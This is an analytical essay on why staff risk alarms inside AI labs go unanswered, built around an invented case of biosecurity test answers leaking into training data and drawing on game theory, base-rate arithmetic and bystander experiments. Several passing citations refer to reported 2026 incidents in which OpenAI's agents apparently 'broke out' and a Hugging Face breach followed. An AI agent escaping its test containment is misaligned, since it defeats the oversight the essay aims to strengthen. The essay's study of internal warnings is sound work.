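# Why risk warnings from staff go unanswered inside AI labs, and what gets them answered

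## What counts as an alarm, and what counts as an answer

AI labs are companies and research institutes that build, test and release large AI models. Most have teams whose job is to find out whether a model is dangerous. Other staff notice risks too, such as an engineer who maintains data storage or a researcher on a different project. An alarm is an unrequested warning from one of them to the organisation that something it is doing carries a risk it is not handling. The receiver is the person or group the alarm goes to.

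Organisational psychologists study employee voice, a broader category that includes raising alarms. It means speaking up at work, unprompted, with concerns, ideas or information meant to improve or protect the organisation. *Voice Echoes* (Nieberle and Fladerer, 2025), a review of what happens after employees speak up, separates "promotive" voice, which offers ideas for doing things better, from "prohibitive" voice, which points out harm and so includes alarms. The distinction matters because most studies measured only promotive voice, even where their theory covered both, and the findings on prohibitive voice are fewer and more mixed. Managers can usually see that someone making a suggestion means well, but they have more room to take a warning that the launch is unsafe as an accusation.

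In an invented case, Marta looks after file storage at a lab that plans to release a model in eight days. In a log of training files, she finds the questions and answers from the lab's biosecurity test, which measures whether the model would help someone make a dangerous pathogen. If the model has trained on the answers, a good score may show only that it remembers them. Biosecurity is not her job and nobody asked her to check, but she posts what she found in the launch chat, which has 400 members.

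If the launch team had sent out a form asking for known problems, her note would have been solicited feedback, and someone would have been waiting for it. Alarms are hard to get answered in large part because nobody is waiting for them.

Marta is also not making a formal legal disclosure. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) protects people who report "breaches" at work, which it defines as acts or omissions that are unlawful, or that defeat the purpose of the rules, in listed areas of EU law. Training on a test may break no law. Disclosures of breaches are usually called "whistleblowing", but some writers use the word more broadly. Mannion (2018), a study of the English health service, applies it to employees who raise concerns about unsafe, unethical or poor care with someone able to act, and an equivalent definition for labs would include Marta. *Speaking up for patient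 safety by hospital-based health care professionals* (Okuyama, Wagner and Bijnen, 2014) excludes whistleblowing to the public or the authorities and reviews only what staff say within hospital teams, which is much closer to an alarm.

An alert from a machine also differs because an engineer sets its threshold and recipients in advance, and getting no answer doesn't affect whether the software sends it again. A person who reads such an alert and tells the lab that nobody is dealing with the problem has raised an alarm.

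### Where an alarm goes

Marta had other places to post. The choice of channel settles who reads the message and, more importantly, who feels bound to reply.

An alarm posted in an open group chat is visible to every member, perhaps including an executive who checks the chat once a week. Nieberle and Fladerer distinguish the targets of a message, whom the sender addresses directly, from the observers, who only witness it. In a chat with 400 members, every reader can reasonably consider themselves an observer.

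An email or direct message to an executive goes to one specific person, who may well have the power to delay a launch. But that executive may get hundreds of messages a day and know little about training logs, and no colleague can see whether Marta got a reply.

Alarms raised through a reporting form or hotline go to a small intake team, usually in compliance, legal or human resources. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is a rare public description of such a system. It defines an "AI Safety Concern" as a good-faith concern that the company's technology could pose a risk of harm to customers, third parties or society. Staff can report one to the Compliance team or to the company's hotline, which accepts anonymous reports. Only people who need to know see the report. Compliance checks with experts whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It can also escalate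 the concern, which means passing it to someone with more authority or expertise, in this case senior leadership, an internal safety group or a board committee.

An on-call page rings the phone of the one engineer on duty, who has to respond within minutes. But labs set up paging for outages and security incidents, and Marta would want to be fairly sure of herself before waking a stranger at three in the morning over a log file.

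OpenAI tells staff that ordinary working discussion is often the best place for safety concerns, because weighing them takes a lot of context. This is sensible, but it means most alarms probably begin where no procedure tracks them. Although managers have a general duty to listen and escalate, the policy's steps for reviewing a safety concern start only once somebody has taken it to Compliance.

### Six stages between a message and an answer

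An answer is a reply in which someone with authority over the matter addresses the claim and says what the organisation will do, or why it will do nothing. Marta's alarm has to pass through six stages before she gets one, and it can stall at any of them.

1. *Seen.* Someone who could do something about it reads the message. Here the head of evaluations muted the launch chat a month ago. Two hundred other people have read Marta's post.
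2. *Understood.* The reader grasps what she is claiming. The launch manager takes it for a question about duplicate files and adds a thumbs-up.
3. *Owned.* One named person, the owner, must see that the lab assesses and answers the alarm. Without an owner, three engineers can understand Marta perfectly and each suppose that the evaluations team has it in hand.
4. *Assessed.* Someone compares the claim with the evidence. In a failed assessment the owner asks a colleague, the colleague says that the lab always filters test questions out before training, and neither of them opens the filter's settings.
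5. *Decided.* Someone with the right to take the decision takes it. Labs that are careful about this write down who may delay a launch or pause a test, and such a written statement sets out decision rights. Where there is none, the owner may confirm that the model trained on the answers and still find nobody who will say yes or no to a delay. The model then goes out on the planned day by default.
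6. *Reported back.* Someone tells Marta. Suppose the lab writes fresh questions, reruns the test and postpones the release by two days, and nobody thinks to mention it to her.

To Marta, the sixth failure looks just like the first, because both times she posted a warning and heard nothing. She will draw the same lesson from both, even though the lab behaved well in one case and badly in the other. The remedies have little in common. For example, a better hotline doesn't help when everybody has read the alarm but nobody is responsible for acting on it.

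The European Union directive has separate terms for the later stages. "Follow-up" is what the recipient does to assess the accuracy of a report and, where relevant, to address the problem. "Feedback" is telling the reporting person what action is planned or taken, and why. News coverage tends to combine the stages. For example, Sabin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs, which covers both a failure to see the signs and a failure to decide what to do about them.

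### What "ignored" can mean

People whose alarms come to nothing often say that the organisation ignored them. The word covers four quite different outcomes.

Marta may get no reply, or the launch manager may thank her warmly, say that safety is everyone's responsibility and do nothing more. The second response acknowledges her warning without assessing it. In one respect this is worse than silence, because Marta may stop pressing, thinking that somebody is checking.

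Now suppose the head of evaluations replies that the launch will go ahead. She explains that the log lists every file the lab downloads, that a filter removes test questions before training, and that she read the filter's output for this model and found the biosecurity questions among those removed. This reasoned refusal counts as an answer, even though Marta did not get the delay she wanted.

The remaining outcome is punishment of the sender. This can be open, such as dismissal, or quiet, such as leaving Marta off the next project. OpenAI's definition of retaliation includes a pattern of deliberately isolating someone and excludes honest feedback and performance management, though retaliation will not always be easy to distinguish from these in practice. Punishment can also accompany any of the other three outcomes, even a refusal backed by excellent reasons.

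People described in a newspaper as "ignored" may have received a reply. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times passage that uses the word for two OpenAI employees worried about the monitoring of tests, although executives had told them that testing must move quickly to keep the release on time. Surveys also group different outcomes together. Mannion cites a 2013 poll by the Royal College of Nursing, the British nurses' union, in which 45% said that their employer took no action after they spoke out, and 24% said that someone had warned them off or discouraged them from whistleblowing. "No action" could mean silence, a polite brush-off or a well-argued refusal, so the 45% is a poor estimate of how many concerns went unanswered.

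Academic measures have a related fault. Nieberle and Fladerer point out that the most common scale for a manager's "endorsement" of employee voice mixes what the manager thinks of a comment (its value, and whether the manager agrees) with what the manager will do about it (take it to a superior and support it there). They propose a scale that measures only whether the manager would carry out what the comment suggests. This is cleaner, but a reasoned refusal would score as low as no reply, even though a manager can answer an alarm well without agreeing with it.

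Staff also learn different things from each outcome. Okuyama and colleagues separate the perceived efficacy of speaking up, a person's judgement of whether it will have any effect, from its perceived safety, the judgement of how it might harm them. Silence and empty thanks damage perceived efficacy and produce futility, the belief that speaking up will change nothing. Punishment damages perceived safety. Psychological safety, a team's shared belief that people can speak up or admit error without punishment or humiliation, is a remedy for fear, but people can feel safe in a team and still think speaking up is pointless.

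### Judging an alarm on what people knew

Some alarms justify delaying a launch and some do not, so labs need a way to tell them apart. The outcome is a bad test of an alarm because of hindsight bias, which is people's tendency to think, once they know an outcome, that it was easier to foresee than it was. This distorts judgement in both directions. If the lab releases the model and nothing goes wrong, Marta looks like a worrier, even if the model had memorised every answer. If the model causes harm by some unrelated route, people will quote her message as the warning that everyone missed.

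If staff raise twenty alarms, each of which correctly identifies a one-in-twenty chance of serious harm, harm will follow one of them on average. Anyone who judges the alarms by outcome will dismiss the other nineteen as false, although all twenty were equally sound and a lab might reasonably have acted on every one.

An alarm is therefore well-founded if the evidence available when the sender raised it supports the claim, whatever happened afterwards. "Available" is best read as available to the organisation, not just to the sender. If the filter's settings, which only the data team can open, show that the test questions never reached the model, then Marta's alarm is unfounded, though she had good reason to raise it. Whether she deserves protection is a separate question, which depends on what she could know. The European Union protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe that their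 information was true "at the time of reporting", and OpenAI likewise asks for a reasonable belief.

Research on voice is inconsistent here. One questionnaire that Nieberle and Fladerer reproduce measures poor voice quality by asking employees whether their suggestions "turned out" to be impractical or of little use, which is the outcome test again. Another approach in their review is to ask recipients whether the content is well-reasoned, achievable, directed at shared goals and new. Recipients are then at least judging the message itself, but an alarm can be correct without being new or offering anything achievable.

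Mannion objects to sorting whistleblowing into warranted and unwarranted, because people dispute what counts as safe or acceptable. This is a good objection when the disagreement is over how much risk to accept. It is weaker against a claim like Marta's, because the test questions either went into training or did not. Many real alarms contain both sorts of claim, and someone assessing them honestly may find one part well-founded and the other a matter of opinion.

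### What each combination costs

If an alarm is either well-founded or unfounded, and either answered or unanswered, there are four combinations.

Answering a well-founded alarm takes somebody's time and may cause a delay. The lab may still accept a real risk and go ahead after looking at it. Its answer is then to say so and give the reason, which leaves a named person responsible for the choice.

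When the alarm is well-founded and nobody answers, the risk remains even though nobody decided to accept it. Marta and some of the others in the chat who saw this happen learn that posting is useless.

Answering an unfounded alarm takes expert time. At forty alarms a month and half a day each, a lab needs roughly one full-time person just to check claims, many of them mistaken. Checking a mistaken claim corrects the engineer's misunderstanding, and perhaps leads the lab to add a line to the log about a filter that runs later.

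An unfounded alarm can do harm if nobody answers it. A busy manager who lets a message slide assumes it is unfounded and is often right, but cannot know that unless someone assesses it. Meanwhile, Marta still believes that the lab is about to release a model based on a worthless test. She tells colleagues, who have no reason to doubt her. She may take it to a regulator or a journalist in good faith, and the lab will then need far more than half a day to deal with it. She also goes on misreading the log, so her next alarm may repeat the mistake, and people who remember this one will discount her when she is right.

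### Why the evidence comes from elsewhere

Very little of what researchers know about how staff warnings are handled comes from AI labs. Staff there raise alarms in private chats and emails, and according to *Call on AI companies*, an appeal to firms to publish their whistleblowing policies, they will probably flag most risks internally first. AIWI, which also campaigns for publication, wrote that AI companies other than OpenAI had not published their policies, so outsiders could not assess them. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) rates OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. But a policy does not show how many alarms staff raised or what happened to them. Cases tend to become public after something has gone wrong, so the known ones are a poor sample of alarms in general.

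Most of the usable evidence comes from hospitals, which have public inquiries, large staff surveys and trials. It transfers imperfectly to AI labs, because a nurse who questions a dose has the patient in the room, whereas the harm that worries Marta may be months away or may never come. Jones and Kelly also note in *Deafening silence* that the healthcare research concentrated on why staff keep quiet, even though several British inquiries found that employees had raised concerns, often over a long period, and their organisations had ignored them. The University of Birmingham's *Speaking Up in Health Care* describes what management researchers call the "deaf effect", the reluctance of senior managers to hear, accept and act on what employees tell them.

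## Models of why a receiver does not respond

A warning can go unanswered because a manager would rather not hear it, but also because everyone who reads it hopes that somebody else will reply. People are less likely to respond to a need when others could respond too, which psychologists call the bystander effect. One explanation is diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less obliged because others share the duty. Diekmann's *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) models this explanation as a game with a calculable outcome. In the game, all the receivers think the warning deserves an answer. A second model, from medicine, deals with receivers who doubt that the warning is true.

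### The volunteer's dilemma

Suppose n people see Marta's post and any one of them could answer it. If somebody does, each of them gains b, the value of having the matter settled. Only a person who answers loses c, the time and trouble of answering, and c is smaller than b. Nobody knows whether the others will answer.

A lone receiver gets b − c if she answers and nothing if she stays silent, so she answers. With two or more receivers, each would still rather answer than have the alarm go unanswered, but would most like a colleague to answer it instead.

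An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which nobody could do better by changing only their own part. To find the symmetric one, let each person stay silent with the same probability, q. Someone who answers gets b − c for certain. Someone who stays silent gets b unless the n − 1 others are all silent too, which happens with probability q^(n−1). If answering were worth more than silence, everyone would answer, and then each could safely stop. If silence were worth more, nobody would answer, and then each would want to. The two must therefore be worth the same:

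b − c = b × (1 − q^(n−1))

This simplifies to q^(n−1) = c/b, so each person stays silent with probability q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)). The probability that nobody answers is q^n = (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

| Receivers | Each answers, c/b = 0.1 | Nobody answers, c/b = 0.1 | Each answers, c/b = 0.5 | Nobody answers, c/b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 90% | 1% | 50% | 25% |
| 10 | 23% | 8% | 7% | 46% |
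| 200 | 1% | 10% | 0.3% | 50% |

In a bigger group, each person is less likely to answer. More surprisingly, the group as a whole is also more likely to leave the warning unanswered. Archetti (2009), in *The volunteer's dilemma and the optimal size of a social group*, derives the same result for animals deciding whether to call out when they spot a predator. In the equation above, a person is indifferent between answering and staying silent only when the chance that all the others stay silent is c/b, whatever the group's size. The chance that nobody answers is c/b multiplied by that person's own chance of staying silent, which approaches 1 as the group grows. Non-response therefore rises towards c/b but never exceeds it.

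The average number of answers is about 2.3 whether there are 10 receivers or 200, so several people often duplicate each other's work, and one time in ten nobody answers.

The game also has n lopsided equilibria, in each of which one particular person answers and everybody else leaves it to her. These are much better for the group, because the alarm always gets an answer and only one person has to go to the trouble of answering. They are also stable, since she knows that nobody else will step in. But the group has no way to settle who that person is. Diekmann concluded that there is a definite answer to what a rational person should do only when the players can talk freely. Archetti suggests that the person who loses least by answering may go first, and gives the example of Florida scrub jays, which take turns as sentinel.

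In a lab, naming an owner does this, and in the model it works without a bonus or threat, provided b is still bigger than c for that owner. That may not be true of an overloaded manager with no time to look at training logs.

### Doubt, and people who are not alike

So far every receiver has been sure that the alarm matters. Suppose instead that a receiver thinks the claim has probability p of being right, and that an answer is worth B if it is. The benefit b is then p × B. If B is ten times c, a receiver who fully believes Marta has c/b = 0.1. One who gives her a 20% chance of being right has c/b = 0.5, and the chance that none of ten such receivers answers is about 46%. A receiver who gives her less than a 10% chance of being right has no reason to answer, even as the only receiver.

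Doubt therefore matters far more than group size once a group has more than a handful of members. Going from 10 receivers to 200 adds two percentage points to non-response, while going from full belief to 20% belief adds 38. On this model, Marta would be much more likely to get a response if she pasted in the log lines that show the test questions or wrote to one person, while moving from a large chat to a medium-sized one would help little.

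The weakest assumption in these models is that receivers are identical. *Volunteering at the Workplace under Incomplete Information* (Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter, 2020) drops it. In its model, the burden of acting depends on a worker's skill and on what else they could be doing, and only that worker knows how large it is. In equilibrium, workers act exactly when this burden, relative to the benefit, is below a cutoff. The cutoff is lower in bigger groups, but uncertainty about group size raises it if the average size stays the same. Members of the launch chat may therefore be slightly more likely to respond because they don't know how many others have muted it.

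Some people also like being the one who helps. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, call them "let-me-do-it" types and argue that they explain why Wikipedia and blood banks work. If one person in a hundred is like this, a group of 10 has a 10% chance of containing at least one, and a group of 400 has a 98% chance. Large groups then do better than small ones, which reverses Diekmann's result. But an eager colleague can give Marta an answer only if that colleague has authority over the matter. Perhaps ten of the 400 people in the chat do, so the relevant group size is ten.

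### How many alarms are true

How much a receiver can reasonably doubt a warning depends first on the base rate, the share of monitored situations in which the feared problem is really present. Suppose the base rate is 2%, and staff raise an alarm about 80% of real problems and 10% of harmless situations. These figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any others.

Out of 1,000 situations, 20 contain a real problem and staff flag 16 of them. Staff also flag 98 of the 980 harmless ones. The lab receives 114 alarms, of which 16 are true, or about 14%:

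(0.02 × 0.80) / (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.10) ≈ 0.14

Concluding that an alarm is 80% likely to be true because staff catch 80% of problems is the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* shows that the rate of false alarms limits the performance of software that watches networks for break-ins. The same is true of staff warnings, because harmless situations outnumber real problems by 49 to 1. If staff caught every real problem, the share of true alarms would rise only to 17%. If they still caught 80% but flagged 5% of harmless situations instead of 10%, it would rise to 25%.

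A manager who thinks that most alarms are nothing is therefore right, on these numbers. It doesn't follow that she can ignore them. An alarm has raised the probability of a real problem sevenfold, from 2% to 14%, and a second alarm from someone who noticed the problem independently would raise it to about 57%. (A colleague who merely repeats what Marta said adds nothing.)

### When to check and when to pause

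Whether 14% is enough depends on what the lab would do about it. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. Below the lower threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the higher one, the doctor should treat without testing. Between the two, the doctor should test and use the result to decide whether to treat. For a lab, checking the claim corresponds to testing, and pausing work corresponds to treating.

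Let L = 100 units be the loss from going ahead when the problem is real, counting harm to everyone affected. Pausing loses D = 20 units whether or not the problem is real, and prevents the larger loss if it is. Suppose first that the lab can't check whether the problem is real, and that the probability it is real is p. Going ahead loses p × L on average and pausing loses D, so the lab should pause when p is above D/L, which is 20%. At 14% it should carry on.

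Now suppose somebody can open the filter's settings and find out for certain whether the problem is real, at a cost of k = 1 unit. The lab always pays for the check but pays for a pause only if the problem is real, so the average cost is k + pD. This is less than the cost of going ahead (pL) when p is above k/(L − D), or 1.25%, and less than the cost of pausing at once (D) when p is below 1 − k/D, or 95%.

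Real checks make mistakes. Let s be the share of real problems that the check detects and t the share of harmless situations that it clears. De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, give the formulas for a test that costs nothing. With the cost k put in, they become:

- check when p is above [k + (1 − t)D] / [s(L − D) + (1 − t)D]
- pause without waiting for the check when p is above [tD − k] / [tD + (1 − s)(L − D)]

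For a check that detects 90% of real problems and clears 95% of harmless situations, the thresholds are about 3% and 67%. The average costs, in units, show why:

| Probability that the problem is real | Go ahead | Check, then decide | Pause at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 2.3 | 20 |
| 14% | 14 | 5.8 | 20 |
| 80% | 80 | 23.6 | 20 |

When only 14% of alarms are real, checking them is still by far the best choice. Checking all 114 alarms would use 114 units. It would find about 14 of the 16 real problems and save 80 units on each, or roughly 1,150 in all. It would also cause about five needless pauses, which would lose about 100 units. The lab would come out more than 900 units ahead.

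The result depends on the first check being a small burden. If that burden were more than about nine units, the lab would do better to go ahead at 14%. This favors starting with an hour's look at the settings and commissioning a full audit only if that look finds something worrying. Following the standard thresholds may even lead to too little checking. Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* traces this to the assumption that a test can only come out positive or negative, when many tests give results in degrees. Someone who looks at the filter can likewise report that it probably worked but a day of records is missing.

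Action thresholds also depend on the stakes. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* explains that doctors may treat suspected malaria even when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but want near certainty before they start chemotherapy. A lab should likewise demand less evidence when the feared harm is large or the pause is short.

People do not seem to set their thresholds this way by instinct. De Rooij and colleagues report that most physicians say they would not treat a patient for tuberculosis if the probability of the disease were below 20% to 50%, although the calculated threshold is around 2% to 3%. One explanation they offer is that harm doctors cause by treating bothers them more than harm they allow by not treating. A launch manager may feel the same about a delay that turns out to be needless and is attributed to her.

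The model also leaves out any harm that could happen during a check. That is reasonable for Marta, who has eight days before the launch, but less so when a test is already running and could do damage in the next hour. Stopping the test during the check is then a separate option, and often little is lost by doing so. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's on-call staff faced such a decision in June 2026 and judged after an alert that a test could continue.

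### What the formulas leave out

In the volunteer's dilemma, silence carries no information about the alarm, but people in a real chat treat it as evidence. Psychologists call the resulting mistake pluralistic ignorance. Suppose an engineer reads Marta's post and gives it a 14% chance of being right. She assumes that if the problem were real, there would be a 90% chance of someone who knows the filter saying so within two hours. After two hours of silence, her estimate falls below 2%, which is too low to justify a check.

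An employee can reasonably take her colleagues' silence as evidence that a warning is not serious, but only if they have checked it. If they are all waiting for each other, their silence contains no information, and two hundred slightly worried people can each conclude that there is no problem. Naming an owner fixes free-riding, where everyone knows that somebody should answer but leaves it to others. To correct the misreading of silence, someone has to post that they have not checked the warning.

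Recipients in a private channel can't see each other's calm faces, but they can make a different mistake. Blair, Thompson and Wuensch point out in *Electronic Helping Behavior* that people on an email list cannot see replies sent only to the sender, and that anyone who opens the message late may assume somebody has already dealt with it.

A receiver who suspects that the others are wrong to be calm may still hesitate to say so in front of them. Ng and Clifton (2026), in *Bystander effect emerges from individual psychological prospects*, model this decision as a gamble between approval and embarrassment. In their formula, a person who minds embarrassment twice as much as she values approval will act only if the chance that at least one onlooker disapproves is below a third. If each onlooker has a 1% chance of disapproving, she will speak up in front of 40 people but not 41. The model therefore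 produces a bystander effect even when nobody is leaving the task to someone else.

The game also leaves out differences in expertise. Most of the people in the launch chat can't tell whether the filter worked, and some will keep quiet to leave room for a colleague who can. Fromell, Nosenzo and colleagues (2019) note in *Are Victims Truly Worse Off in the Presence of Bystanders?* that this kind of holding back can come from concern for the person in need and can improve the help that arrives. Holding back fails when the expert has muted the chat. The game allows only an answer or silence, but a person without the expertise could, with almost no effort, pass the alarm to someone who has it.

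Competing deadlines make warnings harder to answer. Half a day spent on a log is a small favour in a quiet month but a serious sacrifice in the week before a launch, when alarms about the launch are most likely to arrive. Whoever answers may also be held responsible for the delay, and so can lose far more than the half-day. Answering also does less good the longer it is put off. *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) presents a version of the game in which the victim loses something in every period without help. After a certain point, the remaining benefit no longer justifies the effort of helping, and nobody helps. If a rerun of the biosecurity test takes two days, Marta's alarm has much less value on the seventh day than on the first.

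### Predictions that evidence can test

1. Each receiver should be less likely to reply as the number of receivers grows. Free-riding and embarrassment both lead to this prediction, so confirming it does little to separate them.

2. The chance that *nobody* replies should rise with the number of receivers if people are alike and play Diekmann's equilibrium. It should fall if some people always help, or if people choose with enough random error, as Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, points out. Studies that report only individual reply rates cannot settle this. Fromell and colleagues calculate that if a lone bystander helps half the time, the rate among three would have to fall below 21% before the victim was worse off. Laboratory results have tended to favour the second view, including those of Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*.

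3. A lone receiver should answer at once, while members of a group should wait. Campos-Mercade uses the delay to tell free-riding from a weaker sense of duty, which would make people less likely to help but would not make them slower.

4. Naming one receiver should bring the reply rate close to that of a lone receiver, even if hundreds of others can see the message.

5. If people misread each other's silence, then an unanswered alarm should do worse where everyone can see that nobody has answered it. A single post saying "I haven't checked this" should undo much of the damage.

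6. Receivers who have seen many false alarms should respond less to the next one. The models imply that their response should follow the share of alarms that are true, and that a cheap check should remain worthwhile at quite low shares. If people instead stop responding altogether after a run of false alarms, they are giving up more than the arithmetic justifies.

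## Experiments on messages sent to groups and on false alarms

Research on the bystander effect began with a staged seizure. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) had each student sit alone in a room and talk over an intercom with recorded voices that the student took for other participants. During the conversation, one of the voices seemed to have a seizure. Among students who believed they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended. That fell to 62% when they believed one other person was listening, and to 31% when they believed four others were.

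Later researchers made the same comparison using chat and email. Their requests were trivial compared with a seizure, but the researchers used the same medium as Marta.

### Written requests to one person or to many

Markey's *Bystander Intervention in Computer-Mediated Communication* (2000) was an early study of group size and responses to online requests for help. According to Blair and colleagues, a research assistant visited 400 chat rooms over 30 days, each with 2 to 19 other people present, and asked how to look up a user's profile. Help took longer to arrive when more people were present. When the assistant asked one person by name, the delay was almost unrelated to the number of people in the room. However, Markey did not assign group sizes at random, and full chat rooms differ from quiet ones in other ways, such as how fast messages scroll out of sight.

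To test the effect of group size, Barron and Yechiam (2002) posed as a female student and emailed 240 people at the Technion, an Israeli technical university, to ask whether it had a biology faculty. Some recipients saw only their own name in the address line, while others also saw four other names. According to Hashout (2007), a blog, 64% of the sole recipients replied, compared with about half of the others. Sole recipients were also twice as likely to send a very helpful reply.

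Blair and colleagues then varied the size of the group. They emailed 400 graduate students, posing as a fellow student who could not find the university library's website. The address line showed 0, 1, 14 or 49 other names, all invented, and they worded the request to match, as in "one of the 15 of you". Of the 100 students in each condition, 38 replied when alone, 33 with one other recipient, and 14 in each of the two larger groups. Non-response therefore did not rise in proportion to group size. Adding one recipient made no significant difference, and neither did going from 15 to 50. Email programs often showed only the first 10 to 15 names, so the two larger lists may have looked much the same.

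Most people who received the message alone also ignored it, and the bystander effect can't explain their silence. Students who did reply were about as helpful in a large group as in a small one.

*Prosocial priming and bystander effect in an online context* (2022) repeated the comparison with 175 students at the University of Palermo. A former student asked for a professor's lecture slides, and only recipients who sent them counted as helping. The reported statistics imply that 18 of 50 lone recipients helped (36%), against 5 of 40 who saw 14 names besides their own (about 13%), which is close to the earlier result. Other students got a version that opened with talk of altruism and solidarity, and the gap disappeared, with about 39% helping alone and 43% in a group. The experimenters credit priming, the idea that words about helping can prompt people to help without their noticing. But psychologists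 dispute how far priming changes behaviour outside the laboratory, and this version was also longer and warmer, so it may simply have been more persuasive.

The effect is less consistent when the sender wants something from every recipient. Lewis and colleagues (2004) used the same four group sizes as Blair but asked people to fill in a survey, and group size made no significant difference. That fits the volunteer's dilemma, because nobody can leave a survey to someone else if the researcher needs everyone's answers. Yechiam and Barron (2003), however, found that nearly 17% of people invited individually to take a survey clicked the link, against 6% of mailing-list members. Of those who clicked, a larger share of the list members finished the survey (50% against 36%).

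### Each person's chance and the sender's chance

A sender mostly cares whether anybody replies. If recipients decide independently, the chance of at least one reply is 1 − (1 − r)^n, where r is each person's reply rate and n is the number of recipients. Blair's reply rates give these results:

| People on the message | Each person's reply rate | Chance of at least one reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 38% |
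| 2 | 33% | 55% |
| 15 | 14% | 90% |
| 50 | 14% | over 99% |

The same calculation for Darley and Latané's students gives 85%, 86% and 84% with one, two and five listeners. If the other listeners had been real, the victim would have been about as likely to get help from five people as from one.

Stalder (2008), in *Revisiting the issue of safety in numbers*, applied this distinction to a 1981 review by Latané and Nida of more than 50 studies, and corrected a small arithmetic error in it. After the correction, when bystanders knew of each other but could not see or hear each other's reactions, at least one person helped in an estimated 89% of groups, compared with 82% of people who were alone. In three email and internet studies, including Blair's, Stalder also found that the chance of getting help rose with the number of recipients.

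Victims were less likely to get help when bystanders could see each other. In real groups where they could, people alone helped 61% of the time on average, and pairs only 51%. Stalder's tests of these groups gave mixed results, with groups overall doing worse than individuals but larger groups doing no worse than smaller ones. He suggests that shared responsibility alone may be too weak to leave a victim without help, and that seeing others do nothing further lowers the chance of help. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the two sets of studies may differ in other ways.

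Fromell and colleagues tested the distinction by putting 252 people in groups of seven, giving each person £10 and letting them offer some of it to an eighth person who had nothing. In half the groups, a random draw selected one of the seven, and that person's choice took effect. In the other half, the draw included only those who had chosen to give, so one giver was enough. People in these groups could leave the giving to someone else, and 33% gave, compared with 44% in the first half, though the difference was only marginally significant. Yet the recipient's chance of getting something was 94% in these groups, compared with 44% in the first half. The recipient would have been less likely to get anything only if the giving rate had fallen below about 8%.

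They also asked participants what they expected the others in their group to do. People who gave nothing expected fewer members to give than the givers expected. Free-riders should expect more members to give, since they hold back because they think somebody else will pay.

This evidence counts against the prediction from Diekmann's equilibrium that a larger group is more likely to leave a request unanswered, but not against the weaker claim that each member does less in a larger group. In another game described by the British Psychological Society, players who heard over a loudspeaker that someone needed help were less likely to give it in groups of five than in pairs. A post in an open chat is much like a loudspeaker announcement, because all the readers know that the others can see it.

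Whether Marta is right to post in a chat with 400 members depends on how many of them could give her a real answer. Suppose that each of those people would reply 14% of the time in a crowd and 38% of the time to a private email, as Blair's students did. If only the head of evaluations can answer, posting in the chat instead of emailing privately cuts Marta's chance of an answer from 38% to 14%, however many other people respond. With four capable readers, the chat gives her a 45% chance, which is better than a single private email, but four separate private emails would give her about 85%. With ten capable readers, the chat gives her 78%. These percentages come from students who were asked for a web address, so only the comparison between group and private messages is useful to her.

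A chat also falls between Stalder's two kinds of group, because its readers can't see each other's faces but can all see that nobody has replied.

### Reply rates in company email

Company records cover far more messages than any experiment, but nobody assigned the recipients at random. Karagiannis and Vojnović studied 315 million emails in *Behavioral Profiles for Advanced Email Features*, sent over three months at a firm with more than 100,000 employees. The number of recipients predicted replies better than anything else they measured. Compared with a sole recipient, each person was about half as likely to reply when an email went to three people, and about a tenth as likely when it went to 20. An email to three people therefore gets about one and a half times as many replies in total as an email to one, and an email to 20 gets only about twice as many.

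Yang, Dumais and colleagues (2017), in *Characterizing and Predicting Enterprise Email Reply Behavior*, measured whether anyone replied at all to about 350,000 opening messages sent in 2000 and 2001 at a now-closed information technology company. The chance of a reply was highest, at roughly 10%, for emails to three to five people, and it declined for longer lists. This doesn't necessarily contradict the experiments, in which longer lists always did better. Emails to many people include announcements and automatic bug reports that nobody needs to answer, which would produce a decline even if people behaved as Blair's students did.

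The median time to the first reply also rose with the number of recipients, from 44 minutes with one to 95 minutes with eight. People on a longer list may be waiting for each other, as Campos-Mercade's model predicts. Yang and colleagues offer this explanation and another, that emails to several people may require more work.

In the same data, emails that contained a request got replies about twice as often as those that did not (15% against 7%). Emails of around 40 words had the highest reply rate, nearly 10%, while those of 500 words got replies less than 3% of the time. Marta's post said what she had found but didn't ask for anything. She might have been more likely to get a reply if she had written two sentences and a question, such as whether the filter removed these files, and attached the log lines. The data don't prove this, because people who write short requests may also ask for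 easier things.

Karagiannis and Vojnović found that employees did not reply noticeably faster to people above them in the hierarchy. Replies were more likely between people who were close in the hierarchy. The chance of a reply was about 13% between a manager and a direct report, and about 8% between people two or three steps from a shared manager. Marta's own manager may therefore be a better first reader than an executive she has never met, provided the manager then escalates.

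*Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload* (2015), a study of one-to-one personal email, found that more than 90% of replies arrived within a day and that the most common reply time was two minutes. With eight days until launch, Marta has little reason to wait more than a day before she tries someone else.

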